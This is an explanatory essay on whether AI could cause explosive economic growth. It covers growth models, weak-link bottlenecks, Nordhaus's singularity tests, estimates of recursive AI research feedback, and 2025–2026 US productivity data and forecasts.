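The draft paper by Davidson and colleagues is similarly sensitive to the figure for software research. In the table's fourth case, growth stops being explosive if the software β, which they describe as hard to estimate, is above about 1.5. Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson works, gives about even odds that feedback from software alone could sustain accelerating AI progress. It puts the odds at 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The model's chip figure could also be too favourable because, as Trammell and Korinek note, it assumes chipmakers owed none of their progress to other industries. If half their progress came from elsewhere, the β for chips would be 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the fourth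 case's total would fall from 1.33 to 1.20.

Hammond's more serious objection is that these numbers may not stay constant. He expects the return on research to fall towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough, and he doubts that estimates from today's economy apply to one many times larger. With all production automated and natural resources earning 5% of income, growth would still accelerate if the return on research fell from 0.32 to 0.06. But if it fell to zero, technology would stop improving and growth would eventually stop.

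He also argues that increasing returns in one industry may not carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria might invest its profits in better ways of making pizza, but customers eventually tire of pizza and turn to hamburgers, which need different ideas. As an economy grows, it may spread its research over more products without improving each one any faster. This is a good reason to doubt models with only one kind of research. The argument applies less to AI software, which could help with research on pizza, hamburgers and computer chips.

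Another of his examples fits the models less well. He points to Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of migrant workers means that each additional one adds little to output. The supply of workers there grows much more easily than everything they work with, whereas in a fully automated economy, factories and equipment would multiply along with the AI workers.

Hammond himself expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, as it spreads from one part of the economy to another. He thinks this faster growth will be temporary, and he struggles to imagine world product growing by 30% a year for long.

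## What could keep growth slow even if machines become very capable?

Most models of explosive growth assume that machines can do nearly everything, or can make up for the tasks they do badly by doing more of the others. If neither is true, a few weak links could limit total output. These are tasks that production can't do without and that improve slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, argues that automation may well speed up growth, but that weak links will delay most of the gain. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, yet they are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Although a computer can solve a set of equations instantly, for example, someone still has to decide which ones to solve.

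### How much would free software add?

The CES function shows how weak links work. In Hanson's version, an elasticity of substitution of one half corresponds to a power of −1. If one group of tasks has a share s of output, the formula becomes

output = 1 / (s/x + (1 − s)/y)

Here x is the group's output and y is the output of all other tasks, both as multiples of today's level, so total output today is 1. If machines make the group's tasks free, x becomes so large that s/x is negligible. If y stays at 1, total output rises to 1/(1 − s).

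Software is about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would raise output to 1/0.98 of its current level, a gain of about 2%. Making half of all tasks free, measured by their share of output, would double output. Similarly, someone who spends half her day writing and half in meetings could do at most twice as much work if the writing took no time.

For other values of the elasticity σ, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). The table gives the gain in output.

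| Tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| A third of output | 11% | 19% | 50% | 240% |
| Half of output | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

If the elasticity is 1 or more, the gain is infinite, because no task is essential.

These figures assume that the other tasks produce no more than before. But automation frees workers to move to tasks that machines can't do. If people did all the work and machines took over half of it, twice as many people would be available for each remaining task. With an elasticity of one half, output would rise fourfold instead of twofold. The gain is still limited, but the simple formula can understate it considerably.

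The best evidence for a low elasticity is what has happened to computers. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) report that computers' share of income in American business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously, but its price fell so fast that businesses now spend a smaller part of their income on it. This is what the formula predicts for an input that can't easily replace others. The evidence is weaker for AI, because those computers were mostly tools for workers, and the income share of computers that can replace workers might not fall in the same way.

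### What past automation contributed

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do. A firm automates a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. At that point the two methods cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises later, as machines keep improving at the task faster than people would have.

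The latest full draft, from March 2026 and marked as preliminary, finds that capital's productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. The gap is at least 3.6 points for American private business since 1950 and 9.5 points for computer manufacturing. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023.

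The main weakness of these results is the measure of automation. No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

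If the true rate were half that, the 3.6-point gap would shrink to 0.1 points and the main finding would disappear. The numbers have also changed between drafts. In January, Jones and Tonetti put the minimum gap at 5 points and called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results.

If the estimates are roughly right, a large share of income can go to scarce tasks. Machines did about four-fifths of the tasks in 2023, but workers still received 58% of the income.

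### How slowly could growth accelerate?

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, letting machines take over research as well as production. Automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. They simulate one path in which machines keep improving as fast as they have in American business as a whole, and another in which all machines improve as fast as those in computer manufacturing.

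On the first path, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. On the second, it is above 6% by 2030 and close to 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, output on the second path becomes infinite before 2060. In newer slides, from May 2026, Jones puts growth on the fast path, which he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", at 13% by 2040.

The dates on the fast path are already too early, since the March draft has it starting in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the country's long-run rate. The delay on this path is more informative than the dates, because machines need some 40 years to take over the last weak links even though the feedback is about twice as strong as an explosion requires.

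If people must always do the last 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year in the model. On the slow path, nobody could tell for about 75 years whether this would happen, because until then growth would be nearly the same whether or not machines could eventually do every task.

If the tasks left to people keep shrinking towards zero without ever reaching it, growth explodes when this ratio is above 1:

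(0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

The automation rate is the share of the tasks still done by people that machines take over each year. The number 1.43 comes from an elasticity of 0.3. The ratio passes 1 at an automation rate of 1.75% a year, and the estimated past rate is 1.7%. The measurements are far too rough to show whether the ratio is above or below 1. Even if it is just below 1, Jones and Tonetti calculate that growth would eventually approach 19% a year, though the transition would be very slow. In this model, weak links mostly delay fast growth, and prevent it only if some tasks are never automated.

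### Could machines take over the weak links?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to the January draft, Dominic Coey argues that nothing in the model is specific to AI. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task, so it can't represent AI systems that improve AI in particular. AI might also change the numbers the model holds fixed, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier results. Coey suggests adding two things to the model: digital workers, whose numbers firms could increase through investment, and research aimed at the tasks that hold production back.

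Firms have always had a reason to aim research at weak links, since scarce tasks are expensive, so the past automation rate already reflects that incentive. Digital workers would change the result more if they could do tasks that earlier machines could not.

A related reply is that the historical trend no longer applies. Earlier machines each did a narrow job, so engineers had to automate tasks one at a time. AI systems that can learn many kinds of work, combined with general-purpose robots, could take over many tasks at once. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, so they would barely show such a change. Someone who expects capable robots by about 2030 could accept the model and still predict growth of 30% a year by 2040.

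Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for decades include caring for a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and teaching a kindergarten class. Some of these tasks may not matter much to growth, since factories can build more factories without kindergarten teachers, for example. Electrical work matters more because new factories need wiring.

The two sides therefore disagree about the automation rate, which can be measured. The table shows how long automation at a constant rate would take to reduce people's share of tasks from 19%, the estimate for 2023, to 1%.

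| Tasks taken over each year, as a share of those people still do | Years to go from 19% to 1% |
|---|---|
| 1.7% (American business since 1950) | 173 |
| 4% (computer manufacturing) | 74 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 30% | 10 |

Explosive growth in the 2030s would require tasks to be automated at roughly the rate in the last row, about 18 times the historical rate. Economists could test whether this is happening by having independent raters review the same list of tasks every year. A task counts as automated only once firms use machines for it, so including tasks that AI has done only in demonstrations would overstate the rate.

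Estimates based on investment also depend on how much of the economy AI reaches. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a calculation by Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter, who assume that technology firms build data centres until another one would earn no profit. Under that assumption, current spending implies that productivity in the AI sector will rise by 170%. Output in 2030 would be 5 percentage points higher if that sector grew to 8% of the economy, and 58 points higher if it grew to 39%. These estimates rest on firms' apparent expectations, which could be wrong.

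### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017) defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year and proposed watching for several signs of it together. In his model, a singularity happens if computers can easily replace other inputs (an elasticity of substitution above 1). With an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and machines that improve by 10% a year, growth looks ordinary for decades and then rises sharply after about 70 years.

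He derived six tests from this model. Two were weakly positive, and extending their trends put the singularity about a century or more away. The table adds newer figures where they exist, mostly from Jones and Tonetti.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Unclear, close to 1 | No: estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 |
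| Accelerating productivity growth | No | No: 0.6% a year from 2003 to 2022 |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes | Yes: from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023 |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | No | – |
| Information technology a rising share of capital | Yes | Doubtful: computers' share of income has fallen |
| Fast productivity growth hidden in other industries | No | – |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year once capital receives about 80% of income. He expected this no earlier than about 2100, give or take 20 years. Capital's share rose by 0.39 percentage points a year between 2000 and 2023, a little more slowly than he projected. At that pace it would reach 80% around 2120. The two sets of figures cover slightly different parts of the economy, so the difference is not significant.

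Nordhaus also checked whether consumers shift their spending towards goods that are quickly getting cheaper, which would raise overall growth. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, they shifted slightly the other way, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Consumption has weak links too, because people don't spend less on rent when, for example, phones get cheaper.

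The updated results are more negative than the originals, but the tests would detect an acceleration late. Extending a straight line is a poor way to predict when an accelerating process will reach a given point, and Nordhaus's own simulation looks unremarkable until shortly before growth takes off. Capital's share of income could also fail to show an acceleration. In one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, it stays near 37% while growth keeps rising.

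### Limits on speed

Even if machines could do every task, construction would still take time, and this would slow growth. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest model, a fully automated economy with very productive machines can grow by 35% a year, but only if new machines start working at once. If factories and power stations take a year to build, growth falls to about 26%. It falls to 18% if they take three years, and to 14% if they take five. Construction delays of a few years therefore rule out 30% growth in this example, though 14% would still be several times today's rate.

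Research could also stay slow because some experiments take years. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, including seven years of trials that follow patients to see whether they stay well. If AI did everything else instantly, each drug would still take seven years. Companies could run more trials at once, but a project that builds on an earlier result would have to wait for that result. Better simulations might replace some trials, once experiments have shown that the simulations are reliable.

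In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, examines how such delays affect AI that improves AI. He calls the time needed for one round of improvement the "generation time". Modelled growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before then, so the generation time must keep shrinking toward zero.

Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they design. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, because a factory has to make the chips, then speed doubles every three months from the fourth doubling on, which caps growth at 16-fold a year.

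This cap depends on each round only doubling speed. If rounds have a fixed length but bring ever larger gains, growth can keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite, as in Roodman's example with generations. A minimum generation time therefore keeps growth from becoming infinite, but capping the growth rate also requires a limit on the gain per round. Ord thinks that such feedback loops by default produce growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite.

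### Limits on the final level

Other limits cap the economy's size, however fast it grows. If energy use per unit of output stayed at today's level, sunlight could support about 13 more doublings of the economy. These would take roughly 300 years at 3% annual growth and 34 years at 30%, so this limit would not prevent several decades of explosive growth.

Scarce resources could matter much sooner if they are weak links. They now earn about 5% of income. With an elasticity of substitution of one half and a fixed supply of resources, unlimited amounts of everything else would raise output to at most 20 times today's level (1/0.05). An economy that kept growing by 30% a year would reach that limit in about 11 years, so growth would have to slow well before then. The models in which land and minerals hardly matter assume that their share of income stays at 5% however scarce they become.

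Nordhaus thinks better technology can overcome such limits. ENIAC, an early computer, needed about 150 kilowatts, while a modern desktop needs 75 watts and uses roughly ten trillion times less energy per calculation. But computing is an unusually favourable case, because engineers can keep shrinking the parts that do a calculation. Smelting a tonne of iron takes a minimum amount of energy, whatever the design. Machines could instead increase the supply of energy and materials by building solar panels and opening mines, but the speed of construction would again limit how fast the economy could grow.

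Regulation can slow growth or limit the level of output. A two-year wait for permission to build a power station delays growth, while a permanent rule that a human doctor must approve every prescription makes the doctor a weak link for as long as the rule lasts. Governments could also restrict AI development directly. Ord lists monthly caps on how much AI systems may improve, compulsory pauses at certain levels of capability and bans on some methods. Such rules would slow world growth for long only if most large economies kept them, because a country that allowed faster growth would soon make up most of the world economy.

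## Is a new acceleration visible yet?

By late 2026, AI systems were improving faster than they had before 2024, and AI companies reported that AI did a growing share of their research, but world economic growth had not sped up. An AI system can pass harder tests without making researchers much faster, and AI researchers can work faster without raising output in other industries.

### A steady rise in capability

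Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score began to rise faster in about April 2024. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Since then the best score has climbed in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models have improved by only 6 points a year.

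So far this looks like one change of pace followed by steady progress, not continuous acceleration. But an index point has no natural size, so a straight line doesn't mean that capability grows by a constant percentage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as the exponential of the index, which makes a 14-point gain a 1.2-million-fold improvement, but another definition wouldn't change its results. Epoch AI also tests for acceleration in the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It takes the logarithm of that length first, so steady doubling doesn't count as acceleration.

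The index can therefore show whether AI progress has changed pace, but not how much more an economy could produce. Its straight line is also some evidence about research productivity. AI companies have roughly doubled or tripled their staff each year, their computing capacity has grown even faster, and AI now writes much of their code. If all this made research much more productive, we would expect the line to bend upwards, unless each further point took more effort than the last.

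### How much faster is AI research?

Most of the evidence comes from the AI companies themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports two figures from Anthropic. AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. By August, AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year.

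Such figures measure activity better than progress. Anthropic also says that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software, and neither is the same as faster research. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Meanwhile, the capability index kept rising at its old pace.

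People also judge their own productivity poorly, and AI companies have commercial reasons to report large gains. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which AI made experienced programmers less productive.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham, who works at METR, and his co-authors ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no further increase in researchers or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra research produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is above 1:

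return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient for each 1% increase in research effort. A more efficient algorithm needs less computing to train a model of a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1.

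They assume that capability rises by 6.5 index points for each unit increase in the natural log of algorithmic efficiency, based on how the index rises with training compute. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and tripling it adds 7, which is half of the index's yearly rise.

They have almost no direct evidence on how much research effort responds to capability, so they calculate how large the response would have to be. Each extra index point would have to make research about 15% more productive (1 divided by 6.5 is 0.15). For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise the company's research productivity by about 15% for the feedback to be strong enough.

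Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual response by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If engineers are now four times as productive, each point has added about 9% to their productivity. That is below 15%, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be getting stronger.

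The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on the return to research. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for this return from three areas of AI research, and another estimate is that efficiency improves tenfold a year. Research effort could also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. The table shows what the same formula gives under these possibilities.

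| Assumption | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Effort grows ninefold a year, efficiency threefold | 0.5 | 31% |
| Both grow threefold (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1 | 15% |
| Lower estimate cited by Chan and colleagues | 1.2 | 13% |
| Higher estimate cited by Chan and colleagues | 1.9 | 8% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, effort threefold | 2.1 | 7% |

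If productivity rose fourfold, each point would add 9%, and the feedback would already be strong enough in the last two rows. If it only doubled, the top of METR's range, each point would add 4%, too little in every row. The fourfold figure probably overstates the effect on research, because it describes engineers' work, and research also depends on computing for experiments.

However, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If AI had not helped during the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight, each recent point would have added 19%. That the feedback is too weak is therefore a reasonable best guess, but small changes in poorly measured inputs could reverse it. The companies could publish the missing data that Cunningham and colleagues say would be most useful: how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how research spending is split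 between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, also think the threshold has not been reached but is probably near. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months if AI took over all AI research, the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else slowed progress. Other things could well slow it, since training a leading model can take three months or more and larger models may need larger experiments.

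A burst of faster research could also be short. For example, some of the programs that run AI on chips already use about half of a chip's capacity, so engineers can at most double the programs' efficiency. Even lasting acceleration might be confined to "narrow" capabilities, such as writing and optimising code, where a computer can check the result quickly. AI would then get much better at improving AI, but its progress at most other work would be no faster than before.

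### Has productivity growth risen?

World growth shows no sign of a new acceleration. At 3.5% in 2025, it was close to its average between 2000 and 2019.

An early effect is more likely to appear in the United States, because most of the leading AI companies are there. Economists usually look at labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. In the US it has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). This increase only brings growth back to about its long-run average.

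Headlines often report one quarter's growth as an annual rate, which swings widely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 4.9%, though productivity was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. The table adds the Bureau's first estimate for the end of 2025 and the two latest quarters.

| Quarter | Growth at an annual rate (first estimate) | Growth over the previous year |
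|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| October–December 2025 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| April–June 2026 | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| July–September 2026 | 3.6% | 2.1% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 by half in one revision, from 1.4% to 2.1%. The yearly figures are steadier and show no upward trend over the last three quarters in the table.

### Did AI cause the rise in 2025?

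Early in 2026, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that AI was already raising American productivity, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. Official statisticians had cut their estimate of job growth by about 403,000, while he put economic growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 3.7%. Strong growth with fewer workers than previously estimated implies higher productivity. He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade.

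Brynjolfsson explains the timing with a "productivity J-curve". Companies that adopt a major technology first spend years retraining staff and reorganising work, which lowers measured productivity. The gains come later. He thought the United States was moving from this investment phase to a "harvest phase".

Later figures weakened his case. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* reports that the first official estimate of growth in that quarter was only 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised productivity growth to 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*. Both figures are well above the previous decade's average, but growth slowed in 2025, when the harvest was supposed to begin. The J-curve is hard to test unless its supporters say in advance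 when the gains should arrive, because they can otherwise explain slow growth as investment and fast growth as harvest.

Critics offer other explanations for the rise. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. That is too high, because his calculation doesn't subtract imported chips, but building a data centre does add to output even if nobody ever uses it to work more productively.

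Changes in who works can raise productivity too. Tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. Suppose half of all workers each produce $100 of output an hour and the other half $50. If a tenth of the second group leaves, average output per hour rises by nearly 2%, although nobody has become more productive.

People and machines may also have worked more intensively. Adjusted for this by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, labour productivity grew by only 0.2% over 2025, compared with 1.8% before the adjustment, according to Delo's *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije*.

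The timing counts against AI as the main cause. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* dates the run of solid productivity growth to late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and hardly any companies had used such a system. Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI, though they expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

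AI has probably made some contribution. An analysis by the San Francisco bank, reported in Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, puts it at 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points so far. About 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but for just under 6% of all working hours. If it raised output in those hours by a quarter, total output would be 1.5% higher. Spread over three years, that would add half a point a year, the top of the bank's range. But in a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

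### What do economists expect?

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. They first forecast American economic growth given everything they believed about AI, then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

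In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Robots can work in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%. The table shows median forecasts of annual growth over the five years leading up to each date.

| Group | 2030, all things considered | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid AI progress |
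|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The all-things-considered forecasts are slightly higher than those of government agencies and private forecasters, who typically predict medium-run growth of about 2%. The rapid scenario raises the economists' median forecast for 2050 by only one percentage point, even though machines in that scenario could do most human work. In the growth models, automation on that scale can lead to growth of 20% a year or more.

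The economists' reasons explain much of this gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, the economists expected companies to adopt AI slowly and thought that power stations, data centres and robot factories would take years to build. They were also told that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it. These are good reasons to expect little change by 2030, but they are less convincing for 2050, twenty years after machines reach that level. Some economists also argued, correctly, that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth, but none has had machines that could replace most workers either.

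The forecasts behind these medians also vary widely. For growth in 2050 with rapid progress, economists' typical range was 1% to 7%, and AI experts' was 2.3% to 9.3%. Some experts forecast well over 10%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive, so further rises in Epoch's index would not settle the disagreement.

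The samples are small and may be unrepresentative. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and used answers from 121, or about 2.5%. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though adjusting for experience and region changed the results little.

### How long can a fast sector stay hidden?

Suppose a small, fast-growing sector, like those that begin Hanson's growth modes, makes up 1% of output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2%. The outcome depends on what happens to the price of its product. If the price holds, the sector's share of output rises like this:

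| Year | Sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| 4 | 13% | 15% |
| 5 | 23% | 24% |
| 6 | 36% | 38% |

Three years before the table begins, the sector made up an eighth of a percent of output and the economy grew by 2.1%. Over those three years, the sector grew eightfold while total growth rose by less than one percentage point, a change that is easy to miss among ordinary ups and downs. Six years later, the economy was growing by more than 30% a year.

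Now suppose the price halves every year as the quantity doubles. People spend the same amount on the product each year, so its share stays near 1%. The sector adds one percentage point to growth each year, and the economy keeps growing by about 3%. Computers, whose share of business income has fallen, were closer to this case.

The first sign of a transformation would therefore be that spending on AI keeps rising as a share of the economy while AI gets cheaper. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but investors still fund much of these companies' spending, so it can grow for a while even if customers don't find AI worth the price.

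A change in AI research could show up at about the same time. Epoch's index would start to rise by more than 14 points a year even if companies added staff and chips no faster than before. Next, people would use AI in far more than 6% of working hours, and productivity would rise in industries that use AI, such as law or insurance, not only in those that build data centres. The effect on total output would appear last.

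Shortages could slow this sequence. Carollo and colleagues report that prices of memory chips and other data-centre supplies have risen sharply, which means suppliers can't yet expand fast enough to meet AI companies' demand.

A shift of income from workers to capital is one of Nordhaus's signs of an approaching singularity. In the third quarter of 2026, workers' share of output in American business fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. But the share was falling long before generative AI existed, so the record low is weak evidence that AI has started to replace workers on a large scale.
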